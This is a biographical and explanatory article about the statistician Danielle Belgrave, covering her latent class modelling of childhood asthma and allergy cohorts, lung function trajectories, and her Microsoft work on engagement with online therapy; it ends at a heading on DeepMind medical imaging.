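# Danielle Belgrave: career and research in machine learning for health

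## Education and early career, from Trinidad to Imperial College London

Danielle Charlotte Belgrave is a statistician and machine learning researcher from Trinidad and Tobago. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote out in advance. Belgrave applies it to medicine, and most of her work concerns the question of why patients with the same diagnosis fall ill in different ways and respond differently to the same treatment. She is a vice president of AI and machine learning at the drug company GSK, formerly GlaxoSmithKline. Her posts, in order, are:

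- 2010–2013: doctoral student at the University of Manchester, on a Microsoft scholarship (thesis dated 2014)
- Between the doctorate and 2015: GSK, first spell
- From 2015: research fellow and faculty member at Imperial College London
- By March 2019, until at least 2021: Microsoft Research Cambridge, where she became a principal research manager
- Between Microsoft and her return to GSK: DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory
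- By 2024: vice president of AI and machine learning at GSK

Conference biographies give only approximate dates for her later jobs. Her biography for a 2021 event run by Applied Machine Learning Days, a Swiss conference, lists her at Microsoft. Her 2024 biography for the Five Islands AI Conference lists her at GSK, with DeepMind among her past employers.

### School and first degrees

A mathematics teacher at her school in Trinidad inspired Belgrave to become a data scientist, according to *Meet Dr Danielle Belgrave* (Anders, 2020), a profile for the Stemettes, a British group that encourages girls to take up science and technology. She studied in London, taking a BSc in business mathematics and statistics at the London School of Economics and then an MSc in statistics at University College London. In 2010 she began a doctorate at Manchester, in which she applied machine learning to asthma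 and allergies in children.

### Why asthma is a statistical problem

Asthma inflames and narrows the airways, causing coughing, breathlessness and wheezing, a whistling sound on breathing out. These symptoms do not show what caused them. Some children wheeze as infants and stop before they start school, some continue, and others start later. These differences are an example of disease heterogeneity, which is variation in symptoms, causes, course or response to treatment among people with the same diagnosis.

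The differences affect which drugs work. In *Disaggregating asthma*, Belgrave, Henderson and colleagues (2017) contrasted two treatments. Mepolizumab acts on one biological pathway, and a count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, predicts reasonably well which patients it will help. Inhaled corticosteroids act on broad mechanisms that several kinds of asthma may share, so many kinds of patients benefit to varying degrees. A trial that reports only the average effect across everyone with asthma hides these differences, and Belgrave and her colleagues called for research to move away from averages.

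Asthma researchers distinguish between phenotypes and endotypes. A phenotype is an observable pattern of disease, such as wheezing that starts early and stops by school age. An endotype is a subtype defined by its biological cause. One phenotype may have several endotypes behind it, just as influenza and malaria can both cause a fever. Custovic, Ainsworth and colleagues (2015), in *The Study Team for Early Life Asthma Research (STELAR) consortium ‘Asthma e-lab’*, described the endotype as a hypothetical construct, which researchers have to infer from the phenotypes they observe. If asthma is several diseases, a study that pools them will dilute the signal from each. Some writers have proposed dropping the word "asthma" altogether, and *The Lancet* published a plea to do so in 2006.

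Genetic associations can be diluted in this way. In one study that Belgrave and her co-authors cited, variants in a region of chromosome 17 were associated with a higher risk of asthma, but only among children who had wheezed during infection with rhinovirus, the usual cause of the common cold. Environmental exposures can be linked to less of one outcome and more of another. Among children with one genotype, heavy exposure to endotoxin, a substance from the cell walls of bacteria, was associated with less eczema and less allergic sensitisation but more non-allergic wheezing. A researcher who treated all of these outcomes as a single allergic disease could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the mix of children in the study.

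Telling the subtypes apart takes time because they look alike at the start. Half of all children wheeze at least once before their sixth birthday, according to *Tracing the path from preschool wheezing to asthma* (Kong, Custovic and Custovic, 2024), and at that stage those who will develop asthma are almost indistinguishable from those who will recover. Researchers therefore use birth cohorts, groups of children recruited at or before birth and examined repeatedly as they grow. Parents report symptoms as they occur, so researchers don't have to rely on asthmatic adults' memories of childhood. Birth cohorts also include children who never become ill, and observations from before the disease began in those who do, whereas medical records start late and cover mostly people who sought care.

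### The Manchester doctorate

Belgrave had three supervisors: Adnan Custovic, Iain Buchan and Christopher Bishop.

Custovic, a specialist in childhood asthma and allergy, provided the medical questions and the study participants. He helped lead the Manchester Asthma and Allergy Study, which began in 1995 and followed around 1,000 people from birth. The oldest were about fifteen when Belgrave arrived, so she could work with observations covering a whole childhood.

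Buchan's field was health informatics, the study of how to record, combine and share medical data. Researchers on five British cohort studies had worded their questions about wheezing differently and asked them at different ages, so the answers could not simply be combined in one table. Custovic, Buchan and others built the "Asthma e-Lab" for these studies, a secure website where data managers matched each study's variables to the others'. It stored every analysis with its data extracts, protocol, code, annotated results and manuscript, so that a researcher at another site could run it again.

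Bishop, of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, contributed expertise in machine learning. He had written one of the field's standard textbooks, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), and he favoured building a model to suit each problem over applying the same general-purpose algorithm to all of them. The tool for this is the graphical model, a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow represents a dependence between two variables, with a probability attached. If a doctor knows that allergy at age three affects wheezing at age five, researchers can draw that arrow before analysing any data. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the model is also causal, and researchers can use it to ask what would happen if one of the causes were changed.

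Microsoft was already working with the Manchester study when Belgrave began. *Understanding Asthma*, a textbook chapter by the Microsoft researcher Winn, traces the collaboration through two papers. All three of Belgrave's future supervisors co-wrote the first, published in 2010, the year she started, and she co-wrote the second, published in 2013. Winn distinguishes predictive machine learning, where only a correct answer matters, from explanatory machine learning, where the goal is to understand the process behind the data, and classes the asthma work as explanatory.

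Belgrave held a Microsoft PhD scholarship from 2010 to 2013, according to *Danielle Belgrave*, a biography for Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting. The scholarship paid for her studies and gave her a supervisor inside Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, years before she took a job there, and access to the laboratory's methods. In an early conference paper, *Bayesian Machine Learning Approaches for Longitudinal Latent Class Modelling*, Belgrave, Simpson and colleagues used Infer.NET, Microsoft's software for probabilistic models, to sort children by their wheezing over the first eight years of life. They combined parents' questionnaires with family doctors' records, and all three of her supervisors were co-authors.

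That paper used a latent variable model, the kind of model on which much of her later research is based. Such a model explains measured data by a latent, or hidden, variable, often a patient's membership of an unobserved group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of infants who wheeze belong to a "transient" group, in which one in ten still wheezes at age eight, and 30% belong to a "persistent" group, in which eight in ten do. Of every 100 such infants, 7 transient and 24 persistent children will still be wheezing at eight. A child who still wheezes at that age therefore has a 24 in 31 chance (about 77%) of belonging to the persistent group. For a child who has stopped, the chance is 6 in 69 (about 9%).

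In a real study nobody knows the percentages, or which child belongs where. The researchers have only the answers, x₁, x₂ and so on, that each family gave at each visit. In its simplest form the model assumes that the answers are unrelated to one another once the group is known, which gives the probability of any sequence of answers as

P(x₁, x₂, …) = Σₖ πₖ · P(x₁ | k) · P(x₂ | k) · …

where πₖ is the share of children in group k, P(x₁ | k) is the probability of the first answer for a child in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The computer looks for shares and probabilities that fit the recorded answers well, then works out each child's chance of belonging to each group, as in the example. If wheezing at three and wheezing at five go together in the data, the model attributes this to the hidden group and not to any effect of the one on the other.

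Belgrave has written about a weakness of the method, which is that it divides children into groups even if no natural groups exist, and the result depends on what the researchers asked. Published studies had found anywhere from two to six wheezing phenotypes, and Belgrave, Henderson and colleagues suggested that the disagreement might merely reflect differences in the questions and their timing, for instance whether a parent reported the wheeze or a doctor confirmed it. A group found by such a model is a phenotype. Researchers need to do further work with genes, blood tests or treatment to show that it has its own biological cause and so corresponds to an endotype.

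Belgrave's thesis is titled *Probabilistic causal models for asthma and allergies developing in childhood*. The University of Manchester's record of it is dated 2014, as cited in *Danielle Belgrave*, a copy of her Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some biographies give 2010–2013, which is probably the term of the scholarship. Descriptions of her subject also vary. Khipu gives it as "Statistics and Machine Learning applied to Health", while *Dr Danielle Belgrave*, a biography from the Royal Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene (RSTMH), gives only "Machine Learning for Healthcare". The thesis title fits both, since probabilistic models belong to both statistics and machine learning. Belgrave and her co-authors later called the line between the two fields "somewhat artificial", because doctors need both to explain the data they have, as statisticians tend to do, and to predict what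 comes next, as machine learning researchers tend to do.

Belgrave received two honours during her Manchester years. In RAISE Summit's *Danielle Belgrave*, a speaker biography from 2025, she listed a Dorothy Hodgkin postgraduate award, which helped fund her doctorate, and the Barry Kay Award of the British Society for Allergy and Clinical Immunology. The second is more telling, because a society of allergy specialists gave it to a statistician. Anders also mentions both awards. The Wikipedia text attributes the Dorothy Hodgkin award to Microsoft, but Belgrave listed it and her Microsoft scholarship as separate sources of support. None of these accounts gives an exact year for either honour.

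### GSK, then Imperial

Belgrave first joined GSK after her doctorate. She stayed only briefly, since she had joined Imperial by the end of 2015. This is the least documented part of her career, and her RAISE Summit biography mentions GSK only as her present employer. Wikipedia cites her former staff profile at Imperial for both this job and the company's Exceptional Scientist Award. Anders dates the award to 2015 and says it recognised work on statistical methods and respiratory medicine. The evidence for the award therefore comes from her own profile and a short article, not from a GSK announcement, but the subject matter fits the work she had just been doing at Manchester.

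Belgrave moved to Imperial on a Career Development Award in Biostatistics from the Medical Research Council, the British government's main funder of medical research. Her project was titled "Unified probabilistic latent variable modelling strategies to accelerate endotype discovery in longitudinal studies". Longitudinal studies, such as birth cohorts, measure the same people repeatedly. She planned to develop the kind of model she had used for wheezing into a general method for inferring biological causes from repeated observations. Belgrave has said that her work at Imperial aimed to understand heterogeneity in asthma and allergic disease and to design new ways to manage them. Khipu dates the award to 2015–2020, while she wrote of four years of funding.

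At Imperial, Belgrave worked in the Department of Paediatrics. Custovic had moved there too. *Asthma Phenotypes in Childhood*, a 2016 review by Deliu, Belgrave and colleagues, lists both of them in the department and Buchan still at Manchester. *Disaggregating asthma*, the fullest statement of her approach from these years, lists all three of her former supervisors as co-authors.

That paper is partly a warning about "big data", the large collections of medical records and biological measurements that were then becoming available. It argues against the idea that data will speak for themselves. A program can find structure in millions of records without anyone asking where the records came from, who is missing from them or whether the pattern appears anywhere else. The paper urges researchers to "blend big data with big reasoning" by using computers to generate hypotheses and then testing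 them in the ordinary scientific way, on carefully described groups of patients.

Bayesian statistics is one way to include the reasoning. Researchers express what they believe before seeing the data as a set of probabilities, then use the data to revise those probabilities. The word "unified" in the title of her award probably alludes to the 2017 paper, which described Bayesian models as a unified framework for estimating how likely a child is to have one allergic disease, or several together, in the light of earlier studies and expert opinion. But turning a clinician's experience into numbers takes training and time and can cost more than collecting new data, and the paper conceded that the advantage of the Bayesian approach "may be overstated". It recommended choosing whichever method suited the question.

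Progress has been slow in finding the endotypes that the award was meant to help identify. In 2017 Belgrave and her co-authors wrote that no biomarker yet reflected the underlying causes of asthma well enough to predict who would develop it. Seven years later, Kong and colleagues, including Custovic, still described asthma endotypes as "mostly unknown".

According to Khipu, Belgrave also worked as a researcher in the healthcare machine learning group at Microsoft Research Cambridge during her fellowship at Imperial. The laboratory had previously funded her doctorate. Khipu described the fellowship as tenured and equivalent to an assistant professorship.

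## Childhood asthma and allergy: models fitted to birth cohorts

At Manchester and Imperial, Belgrave looked for groups of children whose symptoms or lung function developed in similar ways. Most of her data came from two English birth cohorts, the Manchester Asthma and Allergy Study (MAAS) and the much larger Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which recruited more than 14,000 pregnant women in and around Bristol in 1991 and 1992. Custovic and Angela Simpson worked on MAAS, and John Henderson and Raquel Granell at the University of Bristol worked on ALSPAC. All four co-wrote her two main cohort studies, one on allergic symptoms and one on lung function. Custovic, Henderson and Simpson conceived the lung function study, and Belgrave, Granell and John Curtin did the analyses.

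### How latent class analysis works

Latent class analysis is a latent variable model for categorical data, such as parents' yes-or-no answers about whether their child has wheezed in the past year. *Associations of wheezing phenotypes in the first 6 years of life*, a 2008 paper by Henderson, Granell, Simpson and others, used answers about wheezing at seven ages, which allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns. The analysis summarises these patterns with a few classes.

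Researchers first choose a number of classes, then estimate each class's share of children and its symptom probabilities at each age. A common method is to start with guesses for these numbers, use them to calculate each child's probability of belonging to each class, recalculate the numbers from those membership probabilities, and repeat until the numbers barely change. With K classes and T checks, there are (K − 1) + K × T numbers to estimate, or 47 for six classes and seven checks.

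The last step is to compute each child's probability of belonging to each class by Bayes' rule:

P(class k | answers) = πₖ · P(answers | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ · P(answers | j)

Here πₖ is again the share of children in class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that class A holds 10% of children, who wheeze at any check with probability 0.8. Class B holds the other 90%, who wheeze with probability 0.05. A child wheezes at the first and third of three checks, but not at the second:

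- Class A: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0128
- Class B: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0021

Out of 10,000 children, about 128 in class A and 21 in class B would have this history. A child with this history therefore has a probability of 128 / (128 + 21), or about 86%, of belonging to class A, even though class A is much smaller. A child who wheezed at only one check would have a 7% chance of belonging to class A. Researchers often assign each child to the most probable class, so the first child would count fully as a member of class A, and a table of class sizes would not show the 14% chance that the child belongs to class B.

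Choosing the number of classes is harder. Researchers usually fit the model several times, with more classes each time, and compare the results using a score such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, p is the number of parameters the model had to estimate, and n is the number of children. A lower score is better, so an extra class has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. Researchers also consider how clearly the children separate into classes and whether the classes make medical sense. In ALSPAC this procedure led to six wheezing classes. Up to age seven, 68% of children wheezed rarely or never, and 10% wheezed in infancy and then mostly stopped, according to *Associations of Different Phenotypes of Wheezing Illness in Early Childhood*, a 2012 paper by Granell,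 Henderson and a colleague.

The main objection to the method is that the classes depend on the study's design as well as on the children. Oksel, Granell, Custovic, Henderson and colleagues, working without Belgrave, tested this in *Causes of variability in latent phenotypes of childhood wheeze* (2019). They took 3,167 ALSPAC children with complete answers at 14 ages and repeated the analysis on random subsets of the data. They found four classes with 500 children, four or five with 1,000, and six with 2,000 or more. Using fewer ages also tended to reduce the number of classes, and different sets of 11 ages could give different numbers of classes.

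Children who never wheezed and children who always wheezed mostly stayed together as the number of classes rose, and most of the reshuffling was among the children in between. The classes also predicted asthma at age 23, which the model had not used. Nearly everyone in the persistent class had asthma at that age, compared with 6% of those whose wheezing had stopped before school. But Oksel and colleagues acknowledged that this might reflect how severe the children's illness was, not different kinds of illness. They had no way of knowing the true number of classes, so they treated the result from the full data as the best available approximation.

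### The atopic march

Doctors have long described childhood allergy as an "atopic march" from eczema to asthma to hay fever. Under British guidelines, doctors were supposed to warn parents of children with eczema that the other diseases could follow. Researchers also ran trials to prevent asthma in children with eczema, but found no evidence of success.

The idea of an atopic march came largely from population averages. In the Manchester cohort, 36% of children had eczema at age one and 23% at age eleven, while rhinitis (sneezing or a runny or blocked nose without a cold, as in hay fever) rose from 1% to 35%. These figures could mean that children moved from one disease to another, or that different children were ill at different ages. Suppose that, of 100 children, 20 have eczema in infancy, a different 20 wheeze at age five, and a different 20 again have rhinitis at age eleven. The averages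 would suggest a march even though no child had more than one disease.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to follow each child. Belgrave, Granell and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Profiles of Eczema, Wheeze, and Rhinitis*, did so for 9,801 children, 8,665 from ALSPAC and 1,136 from MAAS. Parents reported all three conditions at about ages 1, 3, 5, 8 and 11. The team then compared three models:

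- **Independent diseases:** whether a child has a disease depends on whether the child had that same disease at the previous check.
- **Atopic march:** eczema at one check also affects the probability of wheezing at the next, and wheezing affects the probability of later rhinitis.
- **Latent profiles:** the child's class explains the whole pattern of symptoms, apart from random variation, and the model imposes no order on the diseases.

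The team tried between 2 and 15 classes. The latent profile model worked best with eight:

| Profile | Children | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No disease | 5,023 | 51.3% |
| Eczema only | 1,506 | 15.3% |
| Rhinitis only | 936 | 9.6% |
| Transient wheeze, gone by age 8 | 755 | 7.7% |
| Persistent wheeze, later rhinitis | 556 | 5.7% |
| Persistent eczema, later rhinitis | 456 | 4.7% |
| Atopic march | 302 | 3.1% |
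| Persistent eczema and wheeze | 266 | 2.7% |

Only 3.1% of the children, or about 6% of those in classes with symptoms, followed the atopic march. Their eczema rarely cleared up by age eleven, contrary to the traditional account. Among children in the four classes with eczema, 60% had eczema alone and 12% were in the march class. Belgrave and colleagues concluded that using eczema to select children for asthma prevention was "flawed", because most children with eczema would never develop asthma.

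At age eight, 71% of children in the march class were sensitised, meaning that they reacted to at least one common allergen in a skin-prick test. Only 14% of children with eczema only and 7% of those with no disease were sensitised.

There were reasons to doubt the size of the march class. The two cohorts recorded very different amounts of rhinitis. At about age five, 28% of the Manchester children had it but only 2% of the ALSPAC children. ALSPAC had no rhinitis data for the first two checks, so the joint model relied on Manchester's data for that part. Still, the team found similar profiles when it analysed each cohort separately. It also tested whether mild eczema had diluted the result, by removing Manchester children whose parents reported eczema but whose doctors had not prescribed a steroid cream. The march class grew to only 7% of the remaining children. The findings of Oksel and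 her colleagues give reasons both to trust and to doubt the result, since the 2014 study had a large sample, which helps to detect small classes, but only five checks.

The study's evidence about causes is weaker. The independent model fitted better than the march model, but neither reached a stable solution, and the team did not evaluate them further. The team suggested that the relationship between the diseases was not causal. But the latent profile model is designed to explain any link between the diseases by the child's class, so its good fit cannot rule out that eczema helps to cause asthma in some children.

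Custovic, Simpson and Granell returned to the question in 2022 with different methods, in a paper with Haider, Fontanella and others, *Evolution of eczema, wheeze and rhinitis from infancy to early adulthood*. They used four British cohorts, including Manchester but not ALSPAC, and first calculated how often the diseases would occur together by chance. If 25% of children have eczema and 30% wheeze, for example, 7.5% would have both by chance alone. Pairs of diseases generally occurred about as often as expected, but all three together were three to six times more common than chance would predict. So the diseases are connected, at least in a small group of children.

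The evidence for the order of the march was weaker. Of 354 children with eczema in their first year, 75% never had all three conditions at once by the end of the study. Of the 157 who did have all three at some point from school age, about a quarter had shown no symptoms in their first year. The team also fitted a model in which children could move between hidden states as they grew. From one age band to the next, a child in the "mainly eczema" state had a 21% chance of moving to the state with several diseases, but only a 1% chance of moving to "mainly wheeze". Haider and colleagues proposed replacing the march with "multimorbidity", the term for having several diseases together without one of them coming first.

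Newer studies have not settled the matter. Sitarik, Eapen and colleagues (2025), in *Phenotypes of Atopic Dermatitis and Development of Allergic Diseases*, applied latent class analysis to eczema in 5,314 American children and found five classes. Every class with eczema had a higher risk of asthma than the class with little or none. Early eczema was associated with food allergy, and later eczema with rhinitis. They kept the idea of a march but noted that only some children with eczema develop the other diseases. *Prediction of allergic disease trajectories from birth up to adolescence* (2026) applied a different clustering method to two German cohorts and placed 4.0% of children in a group with several allergic diseases and 2.2% in a group with persistent eczema and rhinitis. Those groups are about as small as the ones Belgrave found.

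By contrast, *The era of advanced therapeutics for pediatric atopic dermatitis*, a 2026 review, states that the march develops in about two-thirds of children with eczema. Differing definitions probably explain part of this gap. A child who has eczema and later hay fever, but never asthma, counts as an example of the march only if the term covers any later allergic disease. Severity also matters, because Sitarik and colleagues cite estimates that asthma follows in about 20% of children with mild eczema and 60% of those with severe eczema. Doctors who mainly treat severe cases will therefore see something like a march more often than researchers who study whole populations. The 2014 result is strong evidence against the march as the typical course of childhood allergy, but it is compatible with early eczema being a warning sign.

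### Lung function

Belgrave's other main cohort study, *Lung function trajectories from pre-school age to adulthood* (*The Lancet Respiratory Medicine*, 2018), used measurements of lung function rather than parents' reports. Lung function peaks in early adulthood and then declines, and people with a low peak are more likely to develop chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. Belgrave, Granell and colleagues asked whether signs of a low peak already appear in childhood.

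The team measured FEV₁, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for someone similar. The Manchester cohort supplied 1,046 participants, tested between ages 5 and 16, and ALSPAC supplied 1,390, tested between ages 8 and 24. They used latent profile modelling, which works like latent class analysis but describes each class by its typical measurements instead of probabilities of a "yes".

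The team found four lung function trajectories in both cohorts: persistently high, normal, below average and persistently low. The persistently low group contained 3.4% of participants in Manchester and 6.7% in ALSPAC. Their lung function stayed below 80% of the expected value, and between a third and a half of them had asthma. The trajectories never crossed, and the team found no group whose lung function declined relative to the expected value.

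Young children cannot do the blowing test reliably, so for infancy the researchers used a third cohort, of 196 children in Perth, Australia, who had taken a different test in their first year. Infants with low results had a higher risk of poor lung function at school age, but about 75% of them moved to a normal or above-average trajectory later in childhood.

In the Manchester data, repeated severe wheezing attacks, allergic sensitisation and exposure to tobacco smoke, all by age three, predicted the persistently low trajectory. Together, these factors distinguished children on this trajectory well from those on the highest one, but less well from all other children. In the second comparison, they correctly identified 82% of the children on the low trajectory and 68% of the others. Because the low trajectory is rare, the factors would produce many false alarms as a screening test and are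 more useful as targets for prevention. Among 1,000 children like those in Manchester, they would flag about 28 of the 34 on the low trajectory and about 311 others, so only about one flagged child in twelve would be on it.

A score based on 77 genetic variants linked to adult lung function was only weakly associated with the low trajectory. Belgrave and colleagues estimated that improving lung function in this group could prevent 23% to 47% of COPD, but they assumed that its members would probably develop the disease. They called the study exploratory and asked for validation in a larger population.

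Later research has supported much of this. *Childhood Environmental Exposures and Adult Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that most people keep roughly the same rank in lung function throughout life, although a few move up or down. The 2018 evidence on low birth weight was inconclusive, but *Lung function trajectories from school age to adulthood*, a 2024 paper by Granell and others that used a related measure, found that low birth weight was associated with a persistently low trajectory.

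The biggest revision came from combining lung function with symptoms. In *Joint modelling of wheeze and lung function from childhood to early adulthood*, Ullah, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to both in 4,645 ALSPAC participants and found six trajectories, which they reproduced in three other cohorts. More than half of the persistent wheezers had normal lung function, while 10% of all participants had reduced lung function but rarely or never wheezed. This second group was more likely to smoke and to have mothers who had smoked in pregnancy. Their lung function was reduced only in relative terms, with most results in the normal range, but doctors who looked only for symptoms would miss them. A model of wheezing alone would also put persistent wheezers with healthy and impaired lungs in the same class.

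### From classes to causes

A class can be useful for prediction without having a biological cause of its own, which is one reason Belgrave and colleagues wanted researchers to test the patterns that computers find. They still saw a use for searching without a specific hypothesis, for instance when blood samples yield many measurements and nobody knows which ones matter. *Classification of Pediatric Asthma*, a 2018 review, points out that categories experts define in advance can miss rare or less obvious patterns.

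One example in the 2017 paper shows how a narrower definition of asthma can help researchers find a mechanism. Belgrave co-authored a genetic study restricted to children with early asthma and repeated severe attacks. It found an association with a variant in the gene *CDHR3*, a gene that had not been linked to doctor-diagnosed asthma in general. Laboratory researchers later found that the gene's protein helps rhinovirus C attach to cells and multiply, and that the variant increases this effect. However, the researchers had defined this subtype by age and severity, not with a latent class model.

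The evidence for the allergy profiles is less developed. Haider and colleagues note that the eight profiles from 2014 have distinct genetic associations. In their own data, children with mutations in the gene for filaggrin, a protein that helps maintain the skin barrier, were two to three times as likely to develop eczema, wheezing and rhinitis together. The mutations were not significantly associated with eczema or wheezing that persisted alone, which suggests a weak skin barrier may contribute specifically to the combined disease.

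## Online therapy records at Microsoft and medical images at DeepMind

At Microsoft Research Cambridge, Belgrave moved from studying childhood allergies to studying depression and anxiety. Her data now came from weekly records of what people did in an online therapy programme, rather than from questions that parents in the birth cohorts had answered every few years.

She started at the laboratory as a researcher. Khipu later listed her as a principal researcher in the laboratory's Healthcare Intelligence group, and the therapy company SilverCloud Health gave her the same title in a July 2020 press release. By 2021, according to her biography for Applied Machine Learning Days, she was a principal research manager in that group.

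### Project Talia

Belgrave's main work at Microsoft was Project Talia, which applied machine learning to mental health care. In October 2019, Microsoft announced the project's partner, SilverCloud Health, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) over the internet. CBT teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious.

In *Project Talia*, Microsoft Research aimed to find out which types of patient respond best to which treatment, tailor the content to each person, predict who would drop out, intervene earlier, and learn which habits of the human supporters help which patients. Microsoft has since retired the project.

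Her closest collaborators were Anja Thieme at Microsoft and Gavin Doherty, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin who co-founded SilverCloud. Aditya Nori, who directed the Microsoft laboratory, and Derek Richards, SilverCloud's chief science officer, also took part. In 2019 Belgrave, Thieme, Doherty and Akane Sano ran a workshop in Cambridge on machine learning for mood disorders, which they described in *Machine Learning Applications*.

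### Five ways of using a therapy programme

The project's main study of patients was *A Machine Learning Approach to Understanding Patterns of Engagement* (2020), by Chien, Enrique and colleagues. Belgrave was the corresponding author and, according to the author notes, helped design the study, analyse the data statistically, write the paper and supervise the work. Four of the twelve authors worked for SilverCloud, and Doherty held shares in the company.

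The researchers started with the records of 67,468 patients who had joined SilverCloud's programme for depression and anxiety between January 2015 and March 2019. They removed 12,864 who had no supporter, which left 54,604. The programme has eight core modules, with reading material, videos, quizzes, a journal and exercises. A trained supporter reviews each patient's activity and sends feedback during the first eight weeks. On average, patients spent just under two hours on the programme in total.

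Chien and colleagues recorded which of the programme's 14 sections each patient used in each of 14 weeks. They then looked for groups of patients with similar histories, as Belgrave had done with wheezing, and cited her 2014 allergy study as a precedent. But a simple latent class model does not suit weekly behaviour, because even within a class, someone who was active last week is more likely to be active this week. The team therefore used a mixture of hidden Markov models. In this model each patient is in one of two hidden states each week, roughly "active" or "inactive". The state determines how likely the patient is to use each section, and the patient's class determines how likely a change of state is. For a patient in class k, the probability of a history y₁, …, y₁₄ is

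P(y₁, …, y₁₄ | k) = Σ P(x₁) · P(y₁ | x₁) · Πₜ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, k) · P(yₜ | xₜ)

where xₜ is the hidden state in week t, the product runs over weeks 2 to 14, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of states. Suppose, with invented figures, that active patients in one class have a 10% chance of becoming inactive each week, and those in another class a 50% chance. If nobody returns, 66% of the first class will still be active after four weeks, but only 6% of the second.

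The team tried 2 to 10 classes and chose five. They measured results with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and a similar one for anxiety. A "reliable" improvement is one too large to be measurement error.

| Type of user | Share of patients | Reliable improvement | Estimated fall in PHQ-9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low engagers | 36.5% | 39.5% | 5.03 |
| Late engagers | 21.4% | 54.8% | 4.41 |
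| High engagers, rapid disengagement | 25.5% | 58.0% | 6.65 |
| High engagers, moderate decrease | 6.0% | 58.8% | 5.39 |
| Highest engagers | 10.6% | 66.9% | 5.88 |

Patients who used the programme heavily and then left quickly had the largest estimated fall in depression scores, although they spent less time on it than the two groups who stayed. In their first two weeks they were more likely than others to use core CBT tools, such as exercises in challenging negative thoughts and scheduling activities. The model also fitted better when it included which sections patients used as well as whether they logged in. Chien and colleagues took this as a sign that the content matters as well as the amount of use.

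Low engagers had a larger estimated fall in PHQ-9 than late engagers, but far fewer of them improved reliably. Missing questionnaires may partly explain this, because the team assumed that the scores of patients who stopped answering changed like those of others in their class. To check this assumption, the team repeated the analysis on the 31,466 patients who had completed at least three PHQ-9 questionnaires. The results were similar, but the check left out 42% of patients, including those about whom the least was known.

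### Why the records cannot show what caused recovery

Nobody assigned patients to use the programme a lot or a little, and whatever led some to use it more may also have helped them recover. The table therefore does not establish that patients should use the programme more. Suppose that 100 patients have stable lives and 70 of them will recover whatever they do, while another 100 have harder lives and only 40 will recover. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second use the programme heavily, 64% of heavy users will recover, compared with 46% of light users, even if the programme has no effect. Chien and colleagues could not adjust for such differences because the anonymised records contained no social or demographic information, not even the patients' sex.

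Feeling better may also affect engagement, either by encouraging someone to continue or by giving them a reason to stop. In *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior*, Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2019) used the term "e-attainment" for the second possibility, in which people leave because they have met their goals but researchers count them as dropouts. Some of the patients who left SilverCloud quickly may have done so for this reason. The classes cover the same 14 weeks as the symptom scores, so they do not establish which changed first.

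The most engaged users were about twice as likely as others to use the relaxation section early on. But a supporter had to unlock that section, so its use partly reflects the supporter's judgement.

The study also had no untreated group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat without treatment, so the average fall of 4.3 points across all patients does not measure the programme's effect.

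Other research supports a modest link between use and recovery. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*, a 2021 meta-analysis, found correlations of around 0.23, which would mean that use accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Randomised trials provide better evidence of cause. McKnight's Senior Living reported one in which Adam Horwitz of the University of Michigan and colleagues assigned 2,079 psychiatric outpatients to SilverCloud, to a mindfulness programme, to personalised feedback or to combinations of these, and found them all similarly effective. The trial compared programmes rather than amounts of use, but it gives reason to doubt that SilverCloud's particular content explains most of the improvement its users report.

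In *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (2023), researchers on the project went on to predict individual outcomes from the same programme's records. SilverCloud Health later announced a randomised trial, with Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, of a prediction tool developed from Project Talia. Such a trial can test whether patients do better when supporters have the predictions.

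### The review of machine learning in mental health

Belgrave also co-wrote a review of the wider field, Thieme, Belgrave and Doherty's *Machine Learning in Mental Health* (2020). The review covered 54 papers on detecting, diagnosing and treating mental health problems, drawn from computing and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems. The papers' data ranged from sensor readings to electronic health records, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Paper on Machine Learning in Mental Health Accepted to ACM ToCHI* (2020).

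They found that researchers too rarely involved the people who would use these systems and collaborated too little across disciplines. They also wanted researchers to think more about the personal, social and ethical consequences of using such systems widely. A model might, for example, correctly predict that a patient will drop out but give the therapist no idea what to do about it.

Project Talia tried to avoid this problem by giving its results to the supporters. Chien and colleagues proposed that supporters should see a patient's likely pattern of use and decide what to recommend, so that a person remained accountable for the decision. Thieme (2021) studied how the supporters worked and asked what they thought of an early version of outcome prediction.

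### DeepMind

Belgrave then joined DeepMind. She was there by April 2023, when Ktena, Wiles and colleagues posted a preprint listing her affiliation with the laboratory. A second preprint, from November 2023, lists her at Google DeepMind, as the laboratory was renamed after a merger that year. When the first paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2024, its affiliations included GSK.ai, almost certainly because she had moved to GSK. An Institute of Physics biography from 2025 gives no title or dates for her time at DeepMind, so her exact position there remains unclear.

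Both papers concern medical images. Belgrave worked on both with Ira Ktena, Ryutaro Tanno, Shekoofeh Azizi, Pushmeet Kohli and Alan Karthikesalingam. She was eighth of 12 authors on the first and twentieth of 26 on the second. The preprints list other people as the main contributors and do not describe her part.

### Synthetic images for under-represented patients

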